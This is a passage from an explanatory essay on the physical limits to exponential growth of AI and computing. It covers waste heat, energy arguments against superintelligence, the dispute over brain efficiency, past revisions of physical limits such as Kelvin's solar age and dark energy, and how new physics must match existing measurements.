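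The preprint's formula also balances sunlight against radiation from a surface at about 255 kelvin, the temperature the Earth would have without its greenhouse effect. Starting from the actual 288 kelvin moves the date about five years earlier.

A second model in the preprint treats AI separately from other energy use and has fusion power growing until the deuterium in the oceans runs out around 2200. The Earth would be uninhabitable long before then, so a shortage of fusion fuel would not be what stopped growth here. If energy use grew by 15% a year until the deuterium ran out, people would be releasing about 170,000 times as much heat as it takes to reach the Kelvin limit. One of the preprint's two authors works at Blue Origin, a rocket company with an interest in moving industry into space.

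Zhu and Zhu base their forecast of a heat bottleneck on a maximum rate of heat release beyond which the Earth's ecology collapses, but they give no number for it. They point out that a complex system can fail suddenly, so the maximum might be far below what a simple calculation suggests. That is possible, but without an estimate of the maximum, it gives no basis for dating the bottleneck.

They also concede that solar and wind power add no net heat, because that energy is already part of the Earth's balance. This is nearly right, though a dark panel on bright desert absorbs some sunlight that the sand would have reflected. Their warning therefore applies to fossil fuels, nuclear power and energy beamed down from space. If its energy use grew 2.5-fold each year from 0.05 terawatts, AI could reach the 1% level in about 11 years, but only if it got nearly all its energy from those sources and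 used it on Earth.

AI could also reduce waste heat elsewhere. Zhu and Zhu give the example of planning better routes for the world's more than 40,000 large ships. They estimate that this takes tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and could save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. They expect that such savings would eventually run out if computing kept growing.

Computers in space would not heat the Earth, but they would still have to radiate their heat away. A surface at 300 kelvin radiates about 460 watts per square metre, so a one-gigawatt data centre needs about two square kilometres of radiating surface. Machines that used the Sun's whole output at that temperature would need as much surface as a sphere 1.7 times as wide as the Earth's orbit. Building this would be an immense project, but the radiation law allows it.

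### Why exponential growth must fail in space

After the Sun, the next energy sources are other stars. Our galaxy has perhaps 200 billion of them, so a civilisation using the full output of one star would need them all after about 38 doublings of its energy use. At one doubling every four months, that would take less than 13 years. Even at 1% growth a year, it would take only about 2,600 years. Light takes tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy, so nobody could reach most of the stars in time.

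*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* calculates when this problem begins. Suppose that a civilisation uses all the starlight inside a sphere of radius X. Its energy supply is proportional to X³, so for energy to grow at a rate r, the radius must grow at r/3. The edge of the sphere then moves outward at rX/3. Since it cannot move faster than light, which travels at speed c,

X ≤ 3c/r

Growth of 1% a year could not continue past a radius of 300 light-years, because the edge of the sphere would have to move faster than light. At 15% a year, the limit is 20 light-years, when the civilisation would have about 130 times the Sun's output.

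The civilisation could keep expanding after that, but its percentage growth would slow. Even if its edge moved at the speed of light, a sphere 1,000 light-years in radius would increase its energy supply by only 0.3% a year. The galaxy's disc is roughly 1,000 light-years thick, so at larger distances the supply would grow with the square of the radius instead of the cube.

The light-speed limit is the firmest part of the physical case against endless exponential growth. It relies on relativity and on stars being spread out through space, so better engineering cannot remove it, although more efficient computers could do more with the same energy. However, the limit applies only after a civilisation has used most of the Sun's output, and all 32 orders of magnitude in Forethought's estimate come before that point.

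### Arguments that superintelligence needs too much energy

Some critics think AI's energy needs will stop it much earlier, before it surpasses people. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argue that today's semiconductor technology is a significant and perhaps insurmountable barrier. They reason that a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population of humans while running on hardware orders of magnitude less efficient than a brain. In an earlier version, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, they claimed that present technology would prevent superintelligence altogether. In the published paper, they call superintelligence highly unlikely in the foreseeable future "based on current computer architectures" and name new technologies as possible solutions.

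The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose a machine needs 1,000 times as much, or 20 kilowatts, to do one person's thinking. Matching a million people would take 20 gigawatts, or 0.1% of the world's present energy use. Matching all eight billion would take 160 terawatts, eight times what people use now. Energy supply could therefore limit a machine that must outthink everyone at once with inefficient hardware, but it is much less of an obstacle to one that matches a million researchers, which might be enough to accelerate AI research a great deal.

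The energy needed for a given task also keeps falling. If better algorithms cut the computing required to a third each year, while chips do 1.5 times as much computing per joule, energy per task falls by a factor of 4.5 each year. The thousandfold disadvantage would then disappear in less than five years. These gains may slow, and companies usually use the savings for harder tasks. But a barrier that shrinks this quickly depends far more on current engineering than on physics.

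Most of the inefficiency in AI training comes from the number of operations, which better software could reduce. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first 20 years. If human learning takes 10^24 operations, as Forethought estimates, the brain performs about 8 × 10^13 operations per joule, only about eight times as many as a chip from early 2025. A training run of 10^29 operations on such chips would use about 2.8 terawatt-hours, or 800,000 times as much energy as the brain. The chips account for a factor of eight in that difference, and the number of operations accounts for the remaining factor of 100,000.

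*Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* gives a different version of the energy argument. It assumes that reversible computing is impractical and that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. The author gives the assumptions about energy a 90% probability and those about returns an 80% probability. For example, a machine with an intelligence of 200 points might use one kilowatt, and raising its intelligence by a few points might take ten times the power.

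The essay says Landauer's limit implies a cost of about one euro per 10^22 operations. A commenter objected that this price reflects current technology, and the arithmetic supports the objection. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, a euro buys 36 million joules, enough for about 10^27 operations at 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. The essay's price is therefore roughly 100,000 times the physical minimum.

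The second assumption is more plausible but harder to turn into a limit. Language models improve more slowly than their size increases. But another commenter noted that gorillas have 56% as many cortical neurons as humans, yet humans are far more than twice as useful economically. A small gain on one scale can be a large gain on another, and nobody has a scale of intelligence that settles which comparison to use.

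A commenter in the same discussion makes a strong argument that no law of physics forbids training an exceptionally intelligent mind with about three megawatt-hours, since the brains of exceptionally intelligent 20-year-olds have used only that much. The commenter priced this energy at $30 at most, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour it costs $300. The essay's author replied that evolution had already spent vast amounts of energy on the 700 megabytes of DNA that each person starts with. The commenter answered that the physical minimum for writing 700 megabytes is about six picojoules. Both are right, because the energy evolution used doesn't affect the minimum for running or training a mind, but finding a design that good may take a great deal of energy.

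Some replies understate the cost of running such a machine. One commenter on the essay said that a computer 10,000 times less efficient than the brain would still have electricity bills below the minimum wage in many countries. Such a computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Electricity would have to cost less than four cents per kilowatt-hour for the bill to fall below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* used a factor of 1,000, which is safer because the bill is then about $2 an hour.

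### Is the brain already near the limit?

If the brain were close to the best that physics allows, its 20-watt power use would be poor evidence that machines can go much further. Jacob Cannell made the fullest case that the brain is close to those limits in *Brain Efficiency*. He pointed out that if practical limits are a million times beyond the brain, hardware could improve by that much after AI reaches human level, and an intelligence explosion could compress two decades of such progress into much less time. If brains are near those limits, reaching human level will use up most of the available improvement.

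His estimate of the brain's minimum energy has these steps:

1. Landauer's limit at room temperature is about 0.02 electronvolts per bit, an electronvolt being 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. Cannell argued that a switch at that energy would be useless because it would be wrong about half the time. Fairly reliable switching takes about 0.1 electronvolts, and very reliable switching about 1.
2. He treated a wire as a chain of tiles about one nanometre long, each of which spends at least this energy to pass on a bit. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, close to what wires in real chips use. A femtojoule is 10^-15 joules.
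3. At this price, the brain's wiring needs roughly 0.1 to 1 watt.
4. A synapse, the junction between two neurons, does something like a multiplication with about 8-bit precision. Because it represents numbers by quantities of charged particles, it needs about 100,000 of them per operation. This adds another 0.1 to 1 watt.

Cannell concluded that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size. He estimated that the graphics chips of 2021 were within one or two orders of magnitude of their own limit.

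*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a forum user called DaemonicSigil, disputes nearly every step. A switch may need a high energy barrier to hold a bit reliably, but a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. The experiment by Jun and colleagues supports this, since their resets were complete and close to Landauer's limit. A digital circuit could also replace the analog synapse. DaemonicSigil calculates that multiplying two 8-bit numbers needs less than 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 by Cannell's method. Moving a bit need not use energy either, because a hard drive drifting through empty space carries its data any distance without using any.

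Steven Byrnes, a physicist, argued against treating a wire as a chain of separate bits. If someone gradually raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole wire at almost the same time, so no tile has to overwrite its old state to copy its neighbour. Another participant in the dispute, spxtr, calculated the losses in a real coaxial cable 100 metres long. With one watt of signal power, the cable would lose about 0.9 watts as heat and could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is a loss of about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure.

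A thick cable can't replace the tiny wires on a chip, and the calculation assumes ideal encoding of the signal, but the example is enough to refute a supposed universal minimum. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* awards prizes to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the claim with a cable. The organiser, a self-described layman, had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but became much more sceptical of it and came to think the tile model was probably invalid.

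Cannell's argument about size had a similar weakness. He used the radiation law to calculate that a brain shrunk tenfold, with the same power, would reach about 1,180 kelvin. A commenter on *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replied that blood cools brains and heatsinks cool chips by direct contact, so radiation hardly matters. Shorter wires would also use less energy. Cannell answered that a coolant can remove only so much heat through a given area, and that shrinking a brain reduces its area faster than its heat production. This is a reasonable engineering point, but a colder or faster coolant would raise that limit.

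In the same exchange, Cannell said that he had meant only conventional computers, which erase bits and lose energy in their wires, and agreed that he should have said so more consistently. Epoch's estimate of 200 times for present chip technology is close to Cannell's 1 or 2 orders of magnitude. He and Forethought therefore largely agree about conventional chips but differ over what might replace them.

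Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, interviewed experts for a report on the brain's computing power, and they tended to doubt that the brain is near the fundamental limit. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computing, expected the way a neuron sends a bit to be very far from the theoretical limit, although he said that cells make proteins very efficiently. Landauer's limit gives a valid cap on the brain's computation, but the cap is probably far too high. The physicist Jared Kaplan compared it to using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

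The brain's 8 × 10^13 operations per joule can be roughly compared with the maximum efficiency allowed by Landauer's limit. The brain is about 5.6 orders of magnitude below that maximum if each operation takes ten bit erasures, and about 4 orders below if each takes 320. Both estimates treat a synapse's activity as arithmetic, which may be misleading. A person needs minutes to multiply two long numbers that a chip multiplies in a billionth of a second, so the comparison between brains and chips depends heavily on the task.

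Even if Cannell were right about hardware, there would still be a lot of room for growth. Cutting Forethought's chip estimate from 6 orders of magnitude to 1 would leave 27 in total. When a commenter suggested building more chips, Cannell replied in 2023 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did not yet produce a million high-end chips a year. Epoch AI expects that by 2030 there could be enough capacity to use the equivalent of 100 million Nvidia H100 chips for training, with a range from 20 million to 400 million. Cannell was arguing against a sudden explosion on existing hardware, and expected mostly smooth progress to a singularity around 2048.

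## What past revisions of physics kept and what they changed

Today's limits leave much room for growth, and physicists may revise them before any machine gets close. The best precedent for a large revision is a nineteenth-century limit on the age of the Sun, which turned out to be too low by a factor of at least nine.

### Kelvin's limit on the age of the Sun

In 1859, Charles Darwin calculated that the Weald, a district of southern England, was 300 million years old. This suited his theory, because natural selection needs a very long time. *Thermodynamics and Sources of Solar Heat, 1846–1862* (1982) recounts how the Glasgow physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, challenged the figure in 1862. His essay *On the Age of the Sun's Heat* relied on two general laws, that energy is indestructible and that it tends to dissipate. The Sun must therefore be using up a finite store of energy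 as it shines, and the size of that store limits how long it can have been shining.

Chemical fuel could not last long enough. Even a Sun made of hydrogen and oxygen in ideal proportions would burn out in less than 3,000 years. Gravity was a much larger source, because matter that falls together from a great distance heats up. For a ball of uniform density with mass M and radius R, the energy released is

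E = 3GM²/5R

where G is the gravitational constant. With modern values for the Sun, this gives 2.3 × 10^41 joules, or about 19 million years of sunshine at the present rate. Thomson's figure was 10 million years, but he thought 50 or 100 million possible because the Sun is denser near its centre. As reprinted in his *Popular Lectures and Addresses*, the essay concludes that the Sun had most probably not lit the Earth for 100 million years, and almost certainly not for 500 million.

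Thomson applied the same reasoning to the future. He wrote that people could not count on many million more years of sunlight unless there were "sources now unknown to us". That reservation applied equally to his reasoning about the past, but he did not repeat it there.

Nuclear fusion is such a source. Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, which also threw the best calculations of the Earth's age into doubt, as AIP's *Kelvin, Wenner and the Ages of the Sun and the Earth* notes. In 1920, the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, and Hans Bethe worked out the nuclear reactions in the late 1930s. Fusion converts about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy. If a tenth of the Sun's mass takes part, that is enough to power the Sun for about ten billion years, which is longer than the solar system's age of about 4.6 billion years, as measured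 from meteorites.

Physicists kept both general laws and, with small corrections, the measurements of the Sun's mass, size and output. Thomson wrongly assumed that he knew every important source of energy. This is closest to a design assumption, because it concerns how the Sun works rather than what the laws forbid. But dropping it took new physics, while an engineer can drop a design assumption at will.

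A limit that depends on a complete list of sources or particles is therefore less secure than one that applies whatever is on the list. Lloyd's memory figure for hot radiation depends on such a list, but his energy figure for the one-kilogram laptop doesn't, because it already counts all of mc². Thomson couldn't know how much energy a kilogram might contain, but in relativity any stored energy adds to an object's mass, so weighing the object counts it. Even a perfect undiscovered process could get at most about 140 times as much energy from hydrogen as fusion does.

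Thomson's limit on the age of the Earth also failed, and for a different reason. In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, he used the rise in temperature with depth to estimate that the Earth had solidified between 20 and 400 million years ago. In 1895, his former assistant John Perry showed that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moves more easily through its deep interior than through its crust. Perry changed only the model of the interior and needed no new law or source of energy.

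Geologists also had independent reasons to think the Earth was much older than Thomson allowed. Critics of today's limits on computing have no comparable evidence, since nobody has observed a machine exceed those limits.

### The correspondence requirement in numbers

Relativity shows how a theory can change the foundations of physics while leaving ordinary predictions almost untouched. For an object of mass m moving at speed v, the energy of motion is

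mc²[1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1] = ½mv² + ⅜mv⁴/c² + …

Relativity's formula for kinetic energy can be written as a series whose first term is Newton's ½mv². At low speeds, the second term is by far the largest correction, and its ratio to Newton's term is ¾v²/c². The Earth moves around the Sun at 30 kilometres a second, one ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so the correction is 7.5 parts in a billion. For a one-kilogram object at that speed, Newton's formula gives 450 million joules and relativity adds about 3.4 joules.

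| Speed | Energy of motion compared with Newton's formula |
|---|---|
| Airliner, 250 metres a second | Higher by half a part in a trillion |
| Earth in its orbit, 30 kilometres a second | Higher by 7.5 parts in a billion |
| A tenth of the speed of light | 0.76% higher |
| Half the speed of light | 24% higher |
| 99% of the speed of light | 12.4 times as high |

Nobody had tested Newton's formula close to the speed of light, so the correspondence requirement left relativity free to differ there.

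In Newton's mechanics, 4.5 × 10^16 joules would accelerate a kilogram from rest to the speed of light, and more energy would take it past. In relativity, no finite amount of energy is enough to reach that speed. Relativity kept all the tested predictions of Newton's mechanics but added a speed limit.

Quantum mechanics added limits too. In classical physics, the exact position of a single particle could in principle encode any number of bits, and nothing like the Margolus-Levitin bound restricted how fast a system could change. But quantum mechanics also made new algorithms possible, such as Grover's and Shor's. The next theory might also add limits, even if people expect it to remove them.

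### Infinite computation and the expanding universe

Physicists have revised the limit on how much computing is possible over the whole future of the universe several times since 1979. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson argued that life in a universe that expands for ever could think for ever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that a living thing can think at a rate proportional to its temperature and uses power in proportion to the temperature squared.

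Suppose that a civilisation halves its temperature. It thinks half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought takes half as much energy. If it has the same number of thoughts at each temperature and then halves the temperature again, the energy it needs is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 units

Each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, so the civilisation has infinitely many thoughts in total but only finitely many by any date. Dyson found that, because very cold matter radiates heat poorly, the civilisation would produce heat faster than it could shed it below a certain temperature. It would then have to hibernate for longer and longer periods, but by his calculation it could still have infinitely many thoughts.

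Dyson also considered a universe that stops expanding and collapses. In the simplest version, light has time to go round the universe only once between the Big Bang and the end. He saw no escape from the final heat. Tipler reached the opposite conclusion in 1986 by assuming that the universe collapses faster in some directions than in others. Light could then make the endless circuits of the universe that he later described to Kurzweil. The mailing-list summary *Entropy in an open universe* explains that these circuits would allow infinitely many calculations in a finite time. If each circuit took half the remaining time, infinitely many would fit, just as infinitely many doublings fit into Solomonoff's four years.

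The collapse would also supply unlimited energy, so computation would become infinite by a definite date. Of all the proposals about the far future, this one comes closest to a real finite-time singularity. It depends on general relativity remaining accurate at densities far beyond any that physicists have tested.

In 1998, two teams announced that distant supernovas (exploding stars) were fainter than expected, which meant that the expansion of the universe was speeding up. A few cosmologists had already considered this possibility. Joshua Frieman and a colleague had begun planning a workshop on "missing energy" in 1997, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026). Physicists now attribute the acceleration to dark energy. Nobody knows what dark energy is, but in the standard model of cosmology it is a constant property of empty space.

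If dark energy is constant, neither Tipler's proposal nor Dyson's works. The universe never collapses, so Tipler's infinite circuits never happen. It also has a horizon, a distance beyond which galaxies recede so fast that their light can never reach us. According to quantum theory, this horizon gives off faint radiation, with a temperature of about 3 × 10^-30 kelvin at the present rate of expansion. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) explains that this radiation stops the universe from cooling arbitrarily close to absolute zero, so living things eventually can no longer radiate away their waste heat. The minimum energy per thought also stops falling, so Dyson's civilisation eventually uses up its finite store of energy.

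Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), calculated how much computing remains possible:

1. The horizon is about 14 billion light-years away.
2. Machines that leave now at nearly the speed of light can send energy home from at most half that distance, a region with an eighth of the volume.
3. The machines turn all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it back. The expansion stretches the radiation on the way, so on average an eighth of its energy arrives. The total is 3.5 × 10^67 joules.
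4. Dividing by Landauer's limit at the horizon's temperature gives 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

Processing the matter where it lies and sending home only the results would give about a sixth of that, because each distant computer would eventually lose contact with home. A reversible computer would not avoid the division by Landauer's limit, because a machine with finite memory that runs for ever must eventually repeat its earlier states, and heat from the horizon would cause errors that take energy to correct.

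Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, could continue for no more than 600 years. Doubling every 18 months for 600 years gives 400 doublings, a factor of about 2.6 × 10^120. The estimate is generous because it ignores existing computing power. Long before 600 years had passed, growth at that pace would use up the Sun's output and reach the light-speed limit on expansion.

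### Evidence that dark energy is changing

The finite total depends on dark energy staying constant, which some recent measurements put in doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, or DESI, on a telescope in Arizona, maps the positions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, so astronomers can use that distance as a ruler to measure how the universe has expanded.

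They describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. If it is constant, w is always −1. To test for change, they usually fit the formula

w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. The present value of w is w₀, and wₐ measures how it has changed. In March 2025, the DESI team combined three years of its data with measurements of the cosmic background radiation, the faint afterglow of the Big Bang. As *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports, the combination favoured changing dark energy at 3.1σ. If dark energy were really constant, chance would produce a preference that strong about once in 500 tries. Physicists usually wait for 5σ, or less than one in a million, before they claim a discovery.

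Adding supernovas gave a stronger or weaker result, depending on the collection. Astronomers then rechecked the supernova data:

| Supernovas added to DESI and the background radiation | First result | After rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| Pantheon+ | 2.8σ | 3.2σ |
| Union3 | 3.8σ | 3.4σ |
| Dark Energy Survey, five years | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

*Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) merged the Pantheon+ and Dark Energy Survey collections, giving 2,884 likely supernovas, and found a 3.3σ preference for change. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes more flexible models, showed only a weak preference. Results from different collections now agree much better than in 2025, but they are far from independent, because the collections share many supernovas and all the results use DESI's map. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) treats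 the original 3.1σ as the most robust figure because it was calculated without supernovas.

The result also depends on the background radiation. In *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses new data from the South Pole Telescope, two of the three supernova collections give less than 3σ. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) considers whether gas in the early universe scattered more of the radiation than cosmologists usually infer. If so, the evidence drops below 2σ even with supernovas included. This explanation requires setting aside the large-scale polarisation data normally used to measure the scattering.

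Checks of DESI's own map still support the result. *A Unified Tracer Analysis of DESI DR2 Baryon Acoustic Oscillations* (2026) regroups the galaxies and gets a significance between 3.2σ and 3.4σ. *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear* (November 2026) added measurements of how matter bends the light of distant galaxies and found a change in the same direction. That analysis also included DESI's data and Dark Energy Survey supernovas, so it only partly confirms the result.

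Cosmologists remain divided. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, who is "very convinced" that the universe's expansion differs from what the standard model predicts. George Efstathiou of Cambridge told Schilling he was even more confident that the DESI team's interpretation was wrong. DESI completed its five-year map in April 2026, and the first papers on the full data should appear by 2027, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea (*Κοσμική ανατροπή*, 2026). The first dark-energy results from Euclid, a European space telescope, are also due next year, according to *Euclid mission data release spans more than 900mn galaxies* (2026).

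Even if astronomers confirmed that dark energy is changing, they would not know how the universe will expand in the distant future. Camilleri and colleagues' best fit has w₀ at −0.861 and wₐ at −0.60. If the formula continued to hold, w would rise above −1/3 when the universe reached 1.9 times its present size, and dark energy would no longer speed up the expansion. But the formula is a straight line fitted to past data, and astronomers have no evidence that it holds in the future.

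García-García, Ferreira and Wolf (2026), in *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy*, show why data about the past leave so many possibilities open. If dark energy comes from a slowly changing field, the field has changed so little that very different theories give nearly the same expansion history. Some of the more elaborate theories also imply an extra force between masses. Measurements within the solar system rule out a noticeable force of this kind, so these theories need a way to make it undetectable there. New theories of the cosmos must therefore also meet the correspondence requirement.

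| Future of the universe | Total computation possible |
|---|---|
| The expansion continues but keeps slowing, as Dyson assumed | Infinite, over infinite time, if his assumptions about life hold |
| The universe collapses, as Tipler assumed | Infinite before a definite date, if he is right about the collapse |
| Dark energy stays constant, as Krauss and Starkman assumed | 1.35 × 10^120 bits |
| Dark energy weakens and settles at a lower level | Finite, but larger |
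| Dark energy fades away completely | Dyson's argument applies again |
| Dark energy weakens so far that gravity reverses the expansion | Tipler's argument applies again |
| w stays below −1 | Finite, and much smaller |

The cosmic limit on computation has moved between infinite and finite mainly because physicists' measurements of the universe's expansion changed, while general relativity and thermodynamics stayed in place. These revisions don't affect Landauer's limit on a chip at room temperature or the energy available from the Sun. The cosmic limit matters for claims about infinite computation, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI could transform the world in the coming centuries.

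### The philosophical dispute over theory change

Philosophers disagree about how much of today's science will survive. In a 1981 paper, Larry Laudan listed theories that were once successful but that scientists now reject. They include the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid, and theories of the ether, a medium in which light waves supposedly travelled. He concluded that a theory's success is poor evidence that it is true.

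Kyle Stanford made a related argument in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*. He pointed out that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories, even when the evidence at the time supported those alternatives equally well. Today's scientists are probably in the same position. Thomson's calculation fits this pattern, although he allowed for a source he could not imagine.

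Yet a limit can remain valid after physicists reject the theory used to derive it. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to show that the maximum efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures it works between. Physicists later abandoned caloric and rederived the result from the second law of thermodynamics, which doesn't depend on what heat is made of. For example, an engine that takes in heat at 500 kelvin and gives it off at 300 kelvin can turn at most 40% of the heat into work.

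Heinz Post argued in 1971 that such survival is normal. He defended a version of the correspondence requirement in which the new theory must also explain why the old one succeeded, and thought the history of physics strongly supported it. Thomas Kuhn had found apparent exceptions in which a successful explanation disappeared for a time. Chemists once explained the similarity of metals by saying that they all contained phlogiston, a supposed fire substance. They lost that explanation when they adopted the oxygen theory, and had no replacement until much later. But the phlogiston explanation was general and included no measured numbers for the new theory to reproduce.

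In 1989, John Worrall proposed that the mathematical structure of a successful theory tends to survive even when physicists abandon its account of what the world contains. His main example was Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects. Fresnel thought light was a vibration in an elastic ether. Physicists now describe it as a wave in the electromagnetic field, which needs no ether, but they still use his equations, which predict that a surface of ordinary glass reflects about 4% of the light that strikes it head-on.

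The example is unusual, since old equations more often survive only as approximations. Stanford also objected that defenders identify the lasting parts of a theory only after they know what has lasted. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to tell which parts of physics are true. It matters less for judging whether a limit holds under familiar conditions, because a new theory must reproduce measurements that already exist.

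Isaac Asimov argued in his essay *The Relativity of Wrong* that theories can be wrong by very different amounts. A flat Earth's surface would curve by zero inches per mile, while a sphere of the Earth's size curves by about 8 inches per mile. Because the Earth bulges slightly at the equator, the true figure ranges from about 7.97 to 8.03 inches. The second correction was much smaller than the first, so calling both the flat Earth and the spherical Earth "wrong" leaves out how much closer the sphere is to the truth.

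Asimov's argument works well for measurements but less well for technology, since a theory that makes only a tiny correction can also reveal an enormous new possibility. Relativity changes the kinetic energy of a one-kilogram object moving at 30 kilometres a second by only 3.4 joules, but it also implies that the object contains 9 × 10^16 joules even at rest. Anyone who claims that new physics would make little practical difference therefore needs to show that it could not reveal a similar possibility in ordinary matter.

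### Carroll's argument about everyday matter

Carroll tries to show this in arguing that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known. His argument relies on the idea of an effective field theory, which is known to be accurate up to some energy, whatever deeper theory holds above it. Castellani (2000), in *Reductionism, Emergence, and Effective Field Theories*, describes how particle physicists came to see the Standard Model, their theory of the known particles, as an effective field theory. The deeper theory might not be a field theory. As *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) explains, an effective theory can fail below some minimum distance and still describe larger distances accurately.

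Carroll's reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Ordinary objects consist of electrons and atomic nuclei, held together by known forces.
2. An undiscovered particle or force can affect these objects only if it interacts with electrons or nuclei.
3. In quantum field theory, the interaction that lets an unknown particle affect a known one also lets collisions between known particles produce the unknown one.
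4. Physicists have carried out such collisions and searched for unexpected forces. Anything they have missed must be too heavy, too short-lived or too weak to matter in everyday life.

Heavy particles have little effect on chemistry because making them takes far more energy than chemical reactions involve. Those reactions involve a few electronvolts per atom, whereas the Large Hadron Collider collides protons at more than 10^13 electronvolts. A particle that took 10^12 electronvolts to make could carry a force over only about 2 × 10^-19 metres, roughly a billionth of the width of an atom. Its effect on a process at one electronvolt would typically be about one part in 10^24, the square of the ratio between the two energies.

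By the same argument, Thomson's mistake would be hard to repeat with ordinary matter. Chemists in 1862 had explored energies of a few electronvolts per atom, while nuclear reactions release millions. Physicists have now explored energies about a million times higher than nuclear energies.

Dark energy is a useful test because it was new physics that did not depend on high-energy collisions, but its effects are noticeable only over enormous distances. A litre of empty space contains about 5 × 10^-13 joules of it, far too little to affect a computer.

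Carroll excludes dark matter, the Big Bang and the insides of black holes from his claim. The claim also does not mean that scientists understand everything the known particles can do together. For example, in 1986 physicists discovered a new family of superconductors, which carry current without resistance at unusually high temperatures, and there is still no generally accepted theory of how they work. Such discoveries could lead to much better computers without changing any fundamental law.

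Critics question whether an argument from effective field theory can cover all possible replacements. Laura Ruetsche argued in 2018 that physicists show a theory to be robust by comparing it with other quantum field theories. That comparison is little evidence about a different kind of replacement. This brings back Stanford's worry about alternatives nobody has thought of. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) similarly notes that some of our best physics isn't quantum field theory at all.

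Steven Weinberg, one of the founders of the Standard Model, wrote in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?* (1997) that any quantum theory would very likely look like a quantum field theory at low energies, provided that it agreed with special relativity at those energies and that distant experiments did not affect each other. He admitted that string theory was already a counterexample to the stronger claim that the final theory itself must be a quantum field theory. His weaker claim still assumes that quantum mechanics holds.

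The cosmological constant is another difficulty. When physicists use effective field theory to estimate the energy of empty space, assuming the theory holds up to the energies where quantum gravity matters, they get about 10^120 times the observed value. Something in this reasoning is wrong, even though the observed effect occurs at very low energies, where the theory usually works. But the same theory predicts the strength of the electron's magnetism to about one part in a trillion, so any correction to the estimate for empty space must leave that prediction almost unchanged.

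Any new theory must reproduce these measurements, so the evidence for ordinary electronics doesn't depend on having imagined every alternative. The same argument applies to some extreme machines, such as Lloyd's laptop. At 587 million kelvin, its radiation would have a typical energy of about 50,000 electronvolts per particle, which is well within the range of existing experiments, though his black-hole computer is outside that range.

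## Testing proposed new physics against existing measurements

Most proposals for escaping a physical limit involve conditions outside the everyday range that Carroll's argument covers. They still have to meet the correspondence requirement, and four questions help to judge whether they do and whether they would matter:

1. Which premise of the limit does the proposal deny?
2. Which limit would disappear if the proposal were right?
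3. Which existing measurements must the new theory reproduce?
4. How much room do those measurements leave, and would an effect that small make a difference?

The answer to the last question should be a number, because an effect of one part in a billion is useless for sending faster messages but could be very valuable in a process that doubles it at every step.

### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

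In September 2011, the OPERA experiment, under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported neutrinos that had apparently travelled faster than light. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, had sent them 730 kilometres through the ground, a trip that takes light 2.4 milliseconds. Over three years the team detected about 16,000 neutrinos, which arrived on average 60.7 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The uncertainty was about 10 nanoseconds, so the result reached 6σ, more than physicists usually require for a discovery.

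The claim contradicted the general law that no signal travels faster than light. If it had been true, the direct effect on communication would have been small. The neutrinos' reported speed exceeded that of light by 25 parts in a million, which would save two and a half years on a message that takes 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The indirect effect could have been much larger, because physicists would have had to rebuild relativity.

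OPERA's report of faster-than-light neutrinos also had to fit older measurements. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light-years away reached the Earth some three hours before its light, as expected, since neutrinos escape from a collapsing star before the explosion reaches its surface. At the speed OPERA reported, they would have arrived about four years early. Those neutrinos had roughly a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so their arrival time didn't rule out the possibility that only energetic neutrinos outrun light. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that energetic neutrinos travelling that fast would lose energy by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons, and that few of the most energetic ones would have reached Italy without such losses. ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, found no sign of this energy loss.

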